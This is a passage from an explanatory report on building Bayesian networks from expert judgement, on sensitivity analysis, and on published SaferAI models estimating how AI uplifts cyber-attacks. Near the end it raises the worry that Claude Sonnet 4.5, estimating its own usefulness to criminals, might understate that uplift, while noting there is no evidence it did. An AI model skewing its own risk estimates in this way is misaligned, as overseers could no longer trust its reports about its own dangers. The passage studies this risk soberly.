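| Ranked nodes, automated | 32 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.003 |
| Functional interpolation, normal | 32 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Functional interpolation, beta | 32 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0 |
| InterBeta, best and worst rows | 8 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.016 |
| InterBeta, parent weights | 11 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| InterBeta, state weights | 18 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
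| InterBeta, row weights | 78 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0 |

The automated version of ranked nodes derives its settings from eight rows that the experts fill in. The zeros for honey bees mean little because that table has only eight rows and functional interpolation requires the experts to fill in all of them, leaving none to interpolate.

Blomaard and colleagues conclude that InterBeta with parent weights is the best method because it combines good accuracy with few questions. The ice table supports this but isn't typical. Over all 16 polar bear tables, InterBeta with parent weights was no more accurate than ranked nodes, and ranked nodes did better on nine of them. Functional interpolation with a beta distribution was more accurate than both. The version of InterBeta with only two rows did better than ranked nodes on the ice table, but its average error over all the tables was twice as large.

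The figure for ranked nodes in the comparison is 16 numbers, but by Laitila and Virtanen's count, the simplest version would need only four for a table with three parents. Ranked nodes would then be the least demanding method compared, though not the most accurate.

Asking for a middle row as well as the best and worst raised InterBeta's error for the ice table from 0.23 to 1.03, although Blomaard and colleagues had expected it to help. The most probable state was still right in about two-thirds of the rows. The reason for the increase is unclear, but the extra row may have made some distributions too narrow, and the Kullback–Leibler measure heavily penalises giving almost no probability to something the experts consider possible.

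The simulated tables were used to test variants of InterBeta, not to compare it with the other methods. Each table had three independent parents, whose correlations with the child ranged from equal and weak (0.23 each) to one dominant parent (0.9, with 0.1 for the other two). ExtraBeta worked better when the means of the good and bad rows were further apart. When one parent dominated, ExtraBeta did about as well as InterBeta if the good row had this parent in its best state, the bad row had it in its worst state, and the experts also supplied weights.

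### What is worth asking

The most useful extra information seems to be how much each parent matters. In the food security table, three parent weights reduced InterBeta's error from 0.18 to 0.03, and adding weights for individual states barely reduced it further. Barons and colleagues, including Mascaro, reached the same conclusion in an earlier study of the food security and honey bee tables. Cain's method also reproduced the honey bee table well, but the experts still had to supply 10 of its 16 entries.

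Barons and colleagues suggest asking experts first for the best and worst rows, then which parent matters most, and then how important each other parent is relative to it, such as "80 per cent as important". The analyst should ask for more only if states have uneven effects, parents interact, or some combination is a special case. How much to ask also depends on how much the node affects the rest of the network, since detailed questions about an unimportant node waste the experts' time.

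They also suggest that calibration questions may be unnecessary with InterBeta, because it reproduced the equally weighted and performance-weighted tables about equally well. This doesn't follow, because a method can reproduce two tables equally well even if one is much more accurate.

### Where interpolation breaks

A dominant parent causes large errors when the rule treats all parents equally. In the food security network, income mattered far more than the other two parents. The experts' average probability of high food security was 0.22 for one row and 0.87 for another, but the two-row version of InterBeta gave both rows the same weight and estimated 0.46 for each. Weighting the parents largely solves this if the dominant parent is important throughout the table.

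Weights don't help when a parent, such as the error-forcing interface, dominates in only one of its states. If an average gives the interface enough weight to be decisive when it is bad, the other factors have no influence when it is good. For ranked nodes, Laitila and Virtanen describe how to fix this by splitting the table by that parent's states and using different settings for each part. This works, but each part adds more settings.

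Interactions between parents cause the same kind of problem. In the piano example, one person succeeds with probability 0.05 and two people with probability 0.9. A rule that interpolates halfway between nobody and two people would give one person a probability of about 0.45, which is nine times too high. But it would be right about two people, where the noisy-OR was wrong, because the expert estimates that row directly.

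InterBeta can represent some interactions through row weights, but each row then needs its own weight. Every row must still lie on the line between the worst and best distributions, so if a combination of parent states produces a distribution off that line, no weight will reproduce it.

Some states have no single order. Fenton and colleagues give the example of workload, where both too much and too little reduce concentration. They add a node with the states "normal" and "abnormal" between workload and concentration. This works if the two extremes have the same effect, but not for something like an attacker's choice between methods, which has no natural order.

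The child's distribution also has to suit the method. A truncated normal has only one peak, and the two most probable states of a ranked node are always adjacent. An expert who thinks an outcome will be either very good or very bad, and seldom in between, can't express this with a single set of ranked-node settings. InterBeta allows two peaks, but only at the ends of the scale.

### Agreement with the experts' own table

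All the errors in the comparison measure distance from the experts' full table, which Blomaard and colleagues treat as the truth, so they don't measure how well a table describes bees, households or polar bears. Fenton and colleagues say that a table filled in by hand is in no sense "correct". A method that perfectly reproduced the telecoms company's table would also have reproduced the inconsistency in it.

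Blomaard and colleagues suggest that an interpolated table may even be closer to the truth than one the experts fill in completely, because interpolation tires them less. This is plausible, but the study can't show it, because the error score can be the same whether interpolation corrects a tired expert's mistake or introduces a new one.

The scores are also a best case, because the program fitted its settings to the complete table, as in the noisy-MAX test. Barons and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumed experts could give weights that perfectly matched their thinking. Blomaard and colleagues call for a trial in which one group of experts fills in a full table, another uses InterBeta and a third uses ExtraBeta. If the quantities were later measured, the trial could also show which table was right.

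Laitila and Virtanen (2018), in *On Theoretical Principle and Practical Applicability of Ranked Nodes Method*, found that ranked nodes gave a good average fit to a large share of the real-world tables they examined, and that the user's choices could considerably change the fit.

Podofillini and colleagues used ranked nodes in a network for harmful actions by nuclear plant operators and tested it on 26 real incidents, including the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Although the incidents were real, the probabilities used to judge the network were an analyst's earlier estimates. The network's results generally rose and fell with these estimates, which lay within its 90 per cent bounds, but matched them less closely for very low and very high risks.

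Asking experts to review the finished table is a weak safeguard. Barons and colleagues describe a study by Hassall and others in which a program filled in the tables and experts could edit them. The experts changed little, mainly because they lacked time or had no strong opinion. Readers can judge such a table only if the analyst publishes the interpolation rule and marks which rows the experts supplied. Podofillini, Mkrtchyan and Dang consider this kind of transparency important for a network's acceptance, especially when the network relies mostly on expert judgement (*Quantification of Bayesian Belief Net Relationships for HRA from Operational Event Analyses*, 2014).

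### What each method asks of the expert

| Method | The expert supplies | Its developers or testers recommend it for |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked nodes | A function, a weight for each parent and a variance | Ratings on an ordered scale, with little data and experts who aren't statisticians |
| Functional interpolation | A full row for every combination of the parents' extremes | A few parents that interact, or rows that differ in uncertainty |
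| InterBeta | The best and worst rows, usually with parent weights | Children whose distribution is flat, has one peak, or has peaks at both ends |
| ExtraBeta | A good row and a bad row of the expert's choice, usually with weights | Experts who don't know the extreme cases, especially if one parent dominates |

The burden on experts depends on how hard the questions are as well as how many there are. Barons and colleagues note that choosing a function and a variance may be easy for an engineer but very difficult for an expert without mathematical training, who might find it easier to say how many households out of 100 would be in each state. Blomaard and colleagues count every number as equally demanding because no better measure exists.

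No published model of AI misuse appears to use any of these methods. They would be less useful in the cyber study, where each step has only two states and few parents. They would be more useful in a network where the attacker's skill, the target's defences and the AI model's ability all affected the same step, because each has a natural order. But an AI model may make little difference until it reaches a certain level of ability, then a large one. A straight line between the weakest and strongest models would then overestimate the risk from those in the middle, so the experts would need to estimate some of the middle rows too.

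## Testing which inputs and assumptions drive the result

Once all its probability tables are filled in, a Bayesian network gives a single probability for an outcome, such as a 6 per cent chance that an attack succeeds. Sensitivity analysis tests how much this result changes when the analyst changes the inputs or the structure. Different kinds of sensitivity analysis can rank the same inputs differently. For instance, an input probability may strongly affect the result but need no further research because the experts already know it well.

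### Changing one number at a time

The simplest analysis changes one probability, x, and holds the others fixed. The probability of interest then follows a formula known as the sensitivity function:

f(x) = (ax + b) ÷ (cx + d)

The constants a, b, c and d depend on the other numbers in the network. The denominator is the probability of the evidence, so without evidence it is constant and the function is a straight line. *Making Sensitivity Analysis Computationally Efficient* (Kjaerulff and van der Gaag, 2000) credits the formula to Castillo and colleagues. The formula saves a great deal of computing because a few runs of the network are enough to find the constants.

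In the commuter network, let x be the probability that Norman is late on a day without a strike, which was 0.1. Then:

P(Norman late) = 0.9x + 0.08

P(strike | Norman late) = 0.08 ÷ (0.9x + 0.08)

The first function is a straight line and the second is a curve. If x is 0.1, the probability of a strike given that Norman is late is 0.47. It rises to 0.82 if x is 0.02, and falls to 0.23 if x is 0.3.

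Analysts often summarise the effect by the steepness of the function at the current value of x, called the sensitivity value:

sensitivity value = |ad − bc| ÷ (cx + d)²

For the curve above, this is 2.5 at x = 0.1, so a small change in x changes the answer by about two and a half times as much. It is 7.5 at x = 0.02 and 0.6 at x = 0.3. If a variable has more than two states, the other probabilities in the row must also change, and analysts usually keep the ratios between them the same. For example, if the row is 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, raising the first entry to 0.6 makes the other two 0.24 and 0.16.

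A low sensitivity value can be misleading because a small change in the input can raise it sharply. *Analysing Sensitivity Data from Probabilistic Networks* (van der Gaag and Renooij, 2001) gives an example from a network for staging oesophageal cancer. One test's false-positive rate was set at 0.07, where the sensitivity value was 0.53. At a rate of 0.02, the sensitivity value would have been 4.74. Van der Gaag and Renooij therefore recommend checking every input with a sensitivity value above 1, and every input close to the bend in the curve that plots the network's output against it.

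They also measure the admissible deviation, which is how far a number can move before the most probable outcome changes. When Norman is late, "no strike" is still slightly more probable than "strike". If x falls from 0.1 to below 0.089, "strike" becomes more probable. A model of misuse doesn't produce a diagnosis, but an analyst can similarly ask how far an input must move before expected harm exceeds a limit.

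Which probabilities affect the result depends on the evidence entered into the network. In the cancer network, 206 of the 932 probabilities affected the estimate of the cancer's stage before the researchers entered any patient's data. With one patient's data, as many as 826 did. An analysis of a misuse network run for one level of AI ability may therefore not apply to another level.

### Why a chain has no most important step

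Suppose a process has three steps with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, each conditional on success at the earlier ones. The probability that all three succeed is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06. Increasing any one step's probability by 10 per cent raises the result by 10 per cent, to 0.066. Equal proportional changes therefore can't rank the steps by their effect on the result, whatever their probabilities are.

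Equal absolute changes produce a ranking. Adding 0.1 to the first step gives 0.072, to the second 0.075, and to the third 0.08. But the third step ranks first only because 0.1 is a larger share of its starting value, 0.3, than of the first step's 0.5. The ranking doesn't show which step is hardest to estimate or easiest to change.

The steps can be ranked by how uncertain their probabilities are or by how much those probabilities could change. If the experts think the first probability is between 0.45 and 0.55 and the second between 0.2 and 0.6, varying the first changes the result only from 0.054 to 0.066, while varying the second changes it from 0.03 to 0.09. The probabilities also differ in how much they can increase. The first can at most double, from 0.5 to 1, but the third, at 0.3, could more than triple.

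The same is true of expected harm when it is a product of attackers, attempts, probability of success and harm, but not when the network contains alternative ways to succeed. In the textbook example, the student tries the library (0.7) and then a friend (0.6), and succeeds with probability 0.88. Raising the library's probability by a tenth, to 0.77, increases the student's chance of success by 3.2 per cent, while raising the friend's by a tenth, to 0.66, increases it by 2 per cent.

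### Varying all the inputs together

Changing one number at a time misses interactions. If two independent steps each succeed with probability 0.1, both succeed with probability 0.01. Raising one to 0.9 gives 0.09, but raising both gives 0.81. Analysts can vary pairs or larger groups of inputs, but the number of possible groups grows exponentially with the number of inputs. In a global analysis, they instead give every input a distribution, vary all the inputs at once, and estimate how much of the uncertainty in the result comes from each.

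Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli (2024), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks*, do this with Sobol indices, which are based on variance. For an input X and a result Y:

first-order index = Var(E[Y | X]) ÷ Var(Y)

total index = E[Var(Y | all inputs except X)] ÷ Var(Y)

E is the average and Var is the variance. The first-order index is the share of the variance that learning the exact value of X would remove, on average. The total index also includes X's interactions with other inputs. If an input's total index is close to zero, analysts can safely fix it at any reasonable value.

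For the three-step chain, suppose the uncertainties are independent and have these standard deviations:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probability | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Standard deviation | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| First-order index | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| Total index | 0.04 | 0.84 | 0.16 |

The second step accounts for most of the uncertainty, although the third has the highest sensitivity value.

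Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli ranked the 55 uncertain probabilities in a network built from a European survey about the pandemic, once by sensitivity value and once by total index. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.46, which is hard to reconcile with their set-up. They analysed a probability without evidence, which is linear in each input, and gave every input the same variance, so the first-order indices should be proportional to the squares of the sensitivity values. Yet in their table, the input with the largest first-order index (0.56) has a sensitivity value of 0.001, while an input with a sensitivity value of 0.10 has a first-order index of 0.13. The method is sound, but these results are weak evidence of how often the two rankings disagree.

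Sobol indices in this form also require independent inputs, and experts' estimates for different steps often rise and fall together. Variance is a poor summary, too, when a few enormous losses dominate it. Borgonovo's delta index avoids both problems by comparing whole distributions:

δ = ½ × E[ ∫ |p(y) − p(y | x)| dy ]

Here p(y) is the distribution of the result, p(y | x) is its distribution once X is known, and E averages over the possible values of X. The index runs from 0 to 1, and is 0 if knowing X doesn't change p(y). Suppose a loss is equally likely to be small or large, and X is equally likely to be high or low. If a high X raises the probability of a large loss to 0.8 and a low X reduces it to 0.2, the index is 0.3. The cyber study uses this index and finds that all four factors contribute similarly to the uncertainty in total risk. However, an input can score highly just because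 it is correlated with another that affects the result.

All these indices depend on the ranges the experts gave. If the experts are overconfident about a step, it will look unimportant.

### Dividing up the uplift

Shapley attribution is for a different problem: how much of the change from the baseline to the AI-assisted world comes from each factor. It originated in game theory as a way to divide a joint gain among players. The analyst switches the factors from their baseline values to their new ones, one after another, and records how much each switch adds. Since the order can matter, the Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

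φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(i and the factors before it) − v(the factors before it)]

In this formula, v is the result when the listed factors have their new values and the others keep their baseline values.

In the bicycle example, attempts rose by half and the success rate doubled, which together added 20,000 dollars to expected harm. The extra attempts add 5,000 dollars if the analyst changes the number of attempts first and 10,000 if the analyst changes it second, so their Shapley value is the average, 7,500. The higher success rate adds 10,000 dollars if it is changed first and 15,000 if it is changed second, so its Shapley value is 12,500. The two values add up to the full uplift of 20,000 dollars.

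The cyber study applies the method to the *logarithm* of risk. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so switching a factor from its baseline value B to its new value U always adds the same amount, whatever the other factors are:

φ = ln U − ln B = ln(U ÷ B)

Each factor now contributes the same amount in whatever order the factors are changed, so averaging over the orders is unnecessary. A factor's Shapley value is the logarithm of the multiple by which it grew, which is ln 1.5 = 0.41 for the attempts and ln 2 = 0.69 for the success rate. In the three-step chain, every step that doubles gets ln 2. The researchers acknowledge this and like the simplicity, but a list of the multiples would contain the same information.

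To compare scenarios, they then convert the values into shares whose absolute sizes add up to 100 per cent. This hides the size of the change, because the total is the same whether risk rises by 1 per cent or tenfold. If attempts double and the success rate halves, the shares are +50 and −50 per cent, even though expected harm is unchanged. A factor can also account for a large share of the uplift but little of the uncertainty, for example if the experts are confident that it will triple.

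### What is worth finding out

Value of information measures how useful an observation would be before anyone makes it. One version uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when the answer is certain and highest when all answers are equally probable:

H(X) = −[P(x₁) × log P(x₁) + P(x₂) × log P(x₂) + …]

value of observing Y = H(X) − E[H(X | Y)]

The entropy of the strike is 0.469 bits. Learning whether Norman is late would reduce it by 0.163 bits on average, and learning whether Martin is late would reduce it by only 0.003, so Norman's lateness is about 60 times as informative. A single observation can still increase uncertainty. If Norman is late, the probability of a strike is close to one half and the entropy rises to almost 1 bit.

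Another version measures how much the information would improve a decision. Suppose a strike would make a train commuter miss a meeting and lose 100 dollars, and a taxi costs 20. Without news, the train is the better choice, with an expected loss of 10 dollars. If the commuter knew for certain whether there would be a strike, they would take a taxi only on strike days, at an average cost of 2 dollars, so the news is worth 8 dollars. If the taxi cost 120, the news would be worth nothing, because it couldn't change the decision.

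In models of AI misuse, the most uncertain input is not always the best one to study. A developer would gain little from an expensive experiment if every plausible result led to the same safeguards. The first-order Sobol index is also an upper bound on how much studying an input can be expected to reduce the variance of the model's result, because it assumes that research reveals the input's exact value. An uplift study or a benchmark gives only indirect evidence of that value.

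### Changing the structure

The tests so far keep the network's arrows and states fixed. To test these, the analyst has to build alternative versions of the network and compare their results.

Leaving out an arrow matters most when the arrow represents a strong effect. In the commuter network, the probability that both men are late is 0.093. If the analyst removes the arrow from the strike to Martin and keeps Martin's overall probability of being late at 0.51, it falls slightly, to 0.087. When both men had Norman's probability table, leaving out the arrow cut the figure by more than half, from 0.073 to 0.029.

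Adding a common cause can change the result much more. Suppose the three steps of the chain have overall probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and that conditions are favourable half the time:

| Common cause | Steps in favourable conditions | Steps in unfavourable conditions | All three succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.060 |
| Weak | 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.072 |
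| Strong | 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.141 |

The weak cause creates correlations of about 0.04 between the steps, but it raises the result by a fifth. The strong cause creates correlations of about 0.3 and more than doubles the result. The result can be at most 0.3, which happens if the third step succeeds only when the other two do. Correctly conditioned probabilities would already include this dependence, but Touzet and colleagues find that published estimates of AI risk tend to leave it out.

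The number of states each variable has can also affect the result. Suppose a student learns none, part or all of a syllabus with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and passes the exam with probability 0, 0.2 or 0.8 respectively. The overall chance of passing is 0.30. An analyst who allows only "learned" and "not learned", and uses 0.8 for everyone who learned, gets 0.48 if partial learning counts as success and 0.24 if it counts as failure.

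The rule for filling a table needs the same kind of test, because a poorly chosen rule can give an answer that is wrong by a factor of nine, as noisy-OR did in the piano movers example.

Onisko and Druzdzel (2024), in *Sensitivity of Bayesian Networks to Errors in Their Structure*, removed nodes, removed arrows or reversed arrows in eight medical networks that a program had learned from patient data. They then measured how well each altered network could tell patients with the most common diagnosis from the others, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. In a network for monitoring babies before birth, removing the most informative 20 per cent of nodes reduced the score from 0.94 to 0.83, and removing 40 per cent reduced it to 0.64. Most of the networks could lose 10 per cent of their nodes or 20 per cent of their arrows with little harm, and even reversing 70 per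 cent of the arrows usually made little difference.

These results are probably too reassuring for misuse models. After each change, Onisko and Druzdzel re-estimated all the tables from the data, which partly offset the loss of accuracy. Nobody can do this for a network built on expert judgement. Reversed arrows did little harm because the re-estimated tables could represent almost the same joint distribution. That is enough for diagnosis, but not for predicting the effect of a safeguard.

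### How precise the numbers need to be

Many builders of Bayesian networks believe that rough probabilities are good enough. Much of the support for this comes from Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues (1996), in *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?*. They tested three networks for liver and bile diseases, with 42 to 245 nodes, by adding random noise to the log-odds of the probabilities:

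new log-odds = log₁₀[p ÷ (1 − p)] + noise

The noise had a standard deviation of 1, 2 or 3. Even at 1, a typical error turns a probability of 0.8 into 0.29 or 0.98. Yet the average probability the networks assigned to the correct diagnosis fell only modestly.

Part of the explanation is that averages hide errors that cancel out. Henrion and colleagues imagine that 70 per cent of patients with certain symptoms have a disease. One system always gives the disease a probability of 0.7. Another gives it either 1 or 0.4, at random and equally often. Both give the correct diagnosis an average probability of 0.58, although the second is much less reliable for any one patient. Many of the diagnoses tested were also almost certain already, so noise hardly changed their probabilities. The researchers warn that networks used for prediction, or built without the noisy-OR, may be more sensitive.

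Later studies were less reassuring. Van der Gaag and Renooij found considerable sensitivity in their cancer network, with one sensitivity value of 6.97. In *Another look at sensitivity of Bayesian networks to imprecise probabilities*, Kipersztok and Wang (2001) tested three networks for diagnosing aircraft faults and found some of them more sensitive than researchers had believed. They also criticised the use of average probabilities.

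Onisko and Druzdzel (2024), in *Sensitivity of Bayesian Networks to Noise in Their Parameters*, repeated the 1996 experiment on a network for 11 liver diseases. The average probability of the correct diagnosis rose as they added noise, but the order of the most probable diseases changed for individual patients. In eight medical networks, noise with a standard deviation below about 0.2 did little harm to the percentage of correct diagnoses, while larger amounts clearly reduced it. Overall, the evidence on diagnosis seems to show that errors are usually harmless unless they are large.

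Probabilities of exactly 0 and 1 are a special case in sensitivity tests. In 1990, Ng and Abramson reported that adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the probabilities in Pathfinder, a network for diagnosing 63 diseases of the lymph system, cut correct diagnoses from 98 to 71 per cent. In *A Sensitivity Analysis of Pathfinder* (Ng and Abramson, 1991), they left zeros and ones unchanged and added the noise to the log-odds. The network then looked robust, and still got 90 per cent right at the highest level of normally distributed noise, 0.25. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because a change of 0.25 in the log-odds they used moves a probability of 0.5 by only about 0.06, but the damage was still much smaller than from noise of about that size in the first study.

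In a diagnostic network, a zero can rule out a disease completely, so changing a zero to a small positive probability, or the reverse, can greatly affect the result. Drużdżel's slides report that one such network was right 60 per cent of the time with probabilities rounded to the nearest hundredth, but only 30 per cent when they were rounded to the nearest tenth, which turned many small probabilities into zeros. An expert who writes 0 for "very unlikely" can therefore distort the result more than one who confuses 0.4 with 0.5.

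As with the swine fever network, little of this evidence applies directly to expected harm, which depends on the probability itself. In a chain of ten steps, independent errors with a standard deviation of 20 per cent at each step produce an error of about 69 per cent in the product. Overconfidence, which did the least damage in Onisko and Druzdzel's tests, can also cause large errors. Moving ten probabilities from 0.8 to 0.9 more than triples their product, from 0.11 to 0.35.

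### Errors that the analysis can't find

If all the experts are wrong in the same way, sensitivity analysis may direct attention away from the mistake. Suppose they agree that the third step of the chain has a probability between 0.28 and 0.32, but the true value is 0.9. The analysis will rank this step as unimportant because the range is narrow, yet the real chance of success is 0.18 rather than the estimated 0.06. The cyber study acknowledges that all its experts could be far from the true value.

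An analyst can partly guard against this by ignoring the experts' ranges and calculating how far each input would have to move to change a decision. If a success probability of 0.12 would justify stronger safeguards, the probability of the third step alone would have to rise to 0.6 to reach it, or that of the first step alone to 1. Reviewers can then ask whether 0.6 can be ruled out.

A missing pathway is harder to test for because changing the existing inputs can't reveal it. The analyst can add a placeholder for "any other route" and see how much it changes the estimate. If the known chain succeeds with probability 0.06 and an independent unknown route with probability 0.05, the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.107, nearly twice the original estimate. But the 0.05 is a guess, and sensitivity analysis can't show whether it is accurate.

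## The published cyber-attack models

The first of the main published models of AI-assisted cyber-attacks came in March 2025, when researchers at SaferAI had experts estimate one step of an attack. In December 2025 they published networks for nine whole attacks. In January 2026 the Berkeley team proposed using networks to decide when an AI model has become too dangerous. Only the nine networks estimate harm, and a language model supplied most of their estimates of uplift.

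### One step of an attack

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tested whether experts could turn a benchmark score into a probability. They described a criminal group attacking a large company and chose one step of the attack, creating and installing malicious software. Professional forecasters had estimated that the group would succeed at this step 25 per cent of the time without AI.

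The benchmark was Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions. The fastest human team's solving time gives a rough measure of each puzzle's difficulty. The researchers picked five puzzles with times between 7 minutes and five and a half hours. For each one, the experts estimated the attackers' chance of success with an AI model that could reliably solve that puzzle but nothing harder. The experts had to assume that the attackers had completed the earlier steps and had unrestricted use of the model.

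The experts put the chance of success at 30 to 35 per cent with the AI models then available, and at 40 to 65 per cent with a model that could solve the whole benchmark. Only seven experts answered every question. SaferAI had invited 20 people and 11 accepted, but two couldn't attend and two left halfway through. The researchers also discarded the answers of two experts who had misunderstood the question. Opinions diverged widely, and the experts had only 15 minutes for each puzzle. The pilot is better evidence that experts can do this kind of exercise than that their answers are right.

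### Nine networks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* extended the idea to whole attacks. The root node of each network is a benchmark score, expressed as the hardest task an AI model can complete in a single attempt. Each step of the attack is a two-state node that depends on this score. The number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes and the damage from a successful attack also depend on the score.

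The researchers considered 24 cybersecurity benchmarks and used two, Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench contains 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. The researchers rejected most of the other benchmarks because these used multiple-choice questions or relied on a language model to mark the answers. They also wanted benchmarks that existing AI couldn't complete, so that the networks could cover future models.

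SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They estimated uplift for only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small companies. That scenario has ten factors and five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to make 50 estimates in each of two rounds. Each estimate consists of four numbers under the IDEA protocol, so each expert had to give 200 numbers a round, plus written reasons. The team limited the work by not asking about factors with a baseline probability of 85 per cent or more.

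For the other scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, answer as five imaginary security experts with different backgrounds. One human expert then checked all its estimates for implausible values.

The team compared the baseline with two levels of AI ability. The "state of the art" level was based on the best scores in October 2025, which were 55 per cent on Cybench and 12.5 per cent on BountyBench. The "saturated" level represented a model that can reliably do every task in both benchmarks. For both levels, the team assumed that all the attackers in a scenario make full use of the AI and that no safeguard stops them, so the results do not forecast what will happen when a company releases a model.

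The baseline is also meant to describe a world in which AI can't solve even the easiest of the benchmark tasks the team used, but attackers may already have been getting some help from AI during the years that the baseline data cover. The team supports the baseline by pointing out that GPT-4o solved only 12.5 per cent of Cybench in May 2024, but that means it could already solve five of the 40 tasks.

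### How the tables stay small

Each step in this design needs only a few numbers. Suppose an attack has ten steps and the benchmark node has six states, one for the baseline and five for the levels of AI ability. If the last step depended on the benchmark and on the outcomes of all nine earlier steps, its table would have 6 × 2⁹ = 3,072 rows. In the cyber study, a step depends only on the benchmark and the previous step, so its table has 12 rows. The six rows for attacks in which the previous step failed stay empty, which is why the researchers call the network underparameterized. Of the other six rows, one holds the baseline, and the experts estimate the remaining five.

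The researchers also reduced the experts' work by linking each factor to only one of the two benchmarks. If a factor depended on both, with six states each, the experts would have to consider 36 combinations instead of six. The drawback is that a model's score on one benchmark can't change the estimate for a factor linked to the other, even if both benchmarks are relevant to that factor.

### What the networks estimate

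With the AI of October 2025, expected harm was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The attackers' level in this table is RAND's scale, from amateurs (1) to the most capable states (5):

| Scenario | Attackers' level | Expected harm | Chance that an attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 1 | Higher | Higher |
| Data theft from companies | 2 | Higher | Not higher |
| Theft and sale of login details | 2 | Higher | Higher |
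| Denial of service | 3 | Higher | Higher |
| Ransomware, small companies | 3 | Higher | Higher |
| Ransomware, large companies | 3 | Lower | Higher |
| Sabotage, small infrastructure sites | 4 | Higher | Higher |
| Sabotage, large infrastructure sites | 4 | Higher | Higher |
| Espionage | 5 | Lower | Not higher |

Phishing by amateurs had the largest proportional increase in harm. Otherwise, the results show no clear relationship between attackers' skill and uplift. Expected harm rose again at the saturated level, and the estimates became more uncertain.

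No single factor explained the increases. Using Shapley values, the researchers found that the same factor could contribute most of the change in one scenario and reduce harm in another. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The language model's written reasons included limits such as a lack of infrastructure and the risk of attracting the police.

The paired scenarios were meant to show whether AI helps attackers take on bigger targets. The ransomware pair showed no clear sign of this, since the number of attackers rose for small companies but hardly changed for large ones. The evidence for infrastructure was mixed, since the number of attackers grew more for large sites but successful attacks grew more for small ones.

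The team advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers for now and suggests using the results for comparisons, such as deciding which risks to tackle first. This is sensible, but an error that affects some factors more than others will also distort comparisons between them, and the language model's estimates seem to contain such an error.

### Language models in place of experts

The researchers had estimates from both human experts and the language model for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. The model's probability estimates were within 6 per cent of the experts' on average and never more than 15 per cent away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were often lower than the experts', by up to 70 per cent.

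These gaps multiply, so if the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage were each 70 per cent lower, expected harm would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027 of the experts' figure, or about 37 times lower. The actual gap in the estimated increase in harm was more than tenfold in places. The gaps also cast doubt on the finding that attempts never contribute most, because that finding depends on the type of estimate where the model differed most from people.

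The close match on probabilities is less impressive than it looks, because the people and the model started from the same baseline and a probability can't go above 1, so they had limited room to disagree. Small differences also compound over a long attack. If the model's estimate were 6 per cent lower than the people's at each of seven steps, its estimate of the attack's overall chance of success would be 35 per cent lower.

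The five expert personas played by the language model agreed with one another more than the real experts did. The team acknowledges that the personas may have been too similar. All five were the same model, so they probably shared the same gaps in knowledge. The real experts' uncertainty also grew as they considered more capable AI, with a few extreme possibilities pulling up the average. The language model's uncertainty showed no such pattern.

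The language model sometimes gave a lower uplift for an AI system that could do a harder task, even though its instructions stated that the system could do all the easier tasks too. The researchers suggest that the model may have been judging how relevant the task was, or that their ranking of the tasks was wrong. Human experts also made odd mistakes. One apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a value only a third of it, and another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability.

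SaferAI's researchers suspect that the language model underestimates the total risk. That follows only if the nine experts' estimates were closer than the model's to the true values, which nobody has measured. The experts' ranges are little help in judging their accuracy, because experts whose best guesses were far from the others' did not consistently give wider ranges. The correlation between a guess's distance from the others and the width of its range varied from 0.08 to 0.8.

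In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues raise the problem of circularity, because the systems making the estimates are of the same kind as those being assessed. The nine networks are an extreme case because Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the estimates and its own Cybench score defined the state of the art, so it was partly estimating how useful it would be to criminals. There is no evidence that it deliberately understated this, but the check by one human expert was a weak safeguard. Jackson and colleagues also cite research by Selby and others in which language models gave inconsistent answers and favoured situations that are common in their training data. Those situations are unlikely to include attacks by elite state hackers, whose methods are mostly secret.

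The case for using language models anyway is mainly practical. The nine scenarios need thousands of estimates, and the nine volunteers had to commit weeks or months to a single scenario. SaferAI's researchers argue that a language model only has to match human forecasters to be useful, because it is much faster and cheaper. So far the comparison covers only one of the nine scenarios, and the model didn't match people on quantities in that one.

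### When AI appears to reduce risk

In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the networks imply that the AI of October 2025 reduces expected harm. The researchers give two explanations. In its written reasons, the language model predicted that current AI tools would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. It also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowered the averages.

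The second effect can reverse the apparent result. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the baseline for some quantity is a PERT distribution with a minimum of 10, a mode of 20 and a maximum of 90, which has a mean of 30. The language model then raises the mode to 22 but narrows the range to 15–30. The new mean is (15 + 4 × 22 + 30) ÷ 6 = 22.2. The mode has risen by 10 per cent, but the mean has fallen by 26 per cent because the range no longer includes the very high values.

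The researchers blame the same effects for negative contributions from individual factors in three other scenarios: data theft, the sale of login details and denial of service. Other factors outweighed the reduction in those cases, so the total still rose, but it may have risen by too little.

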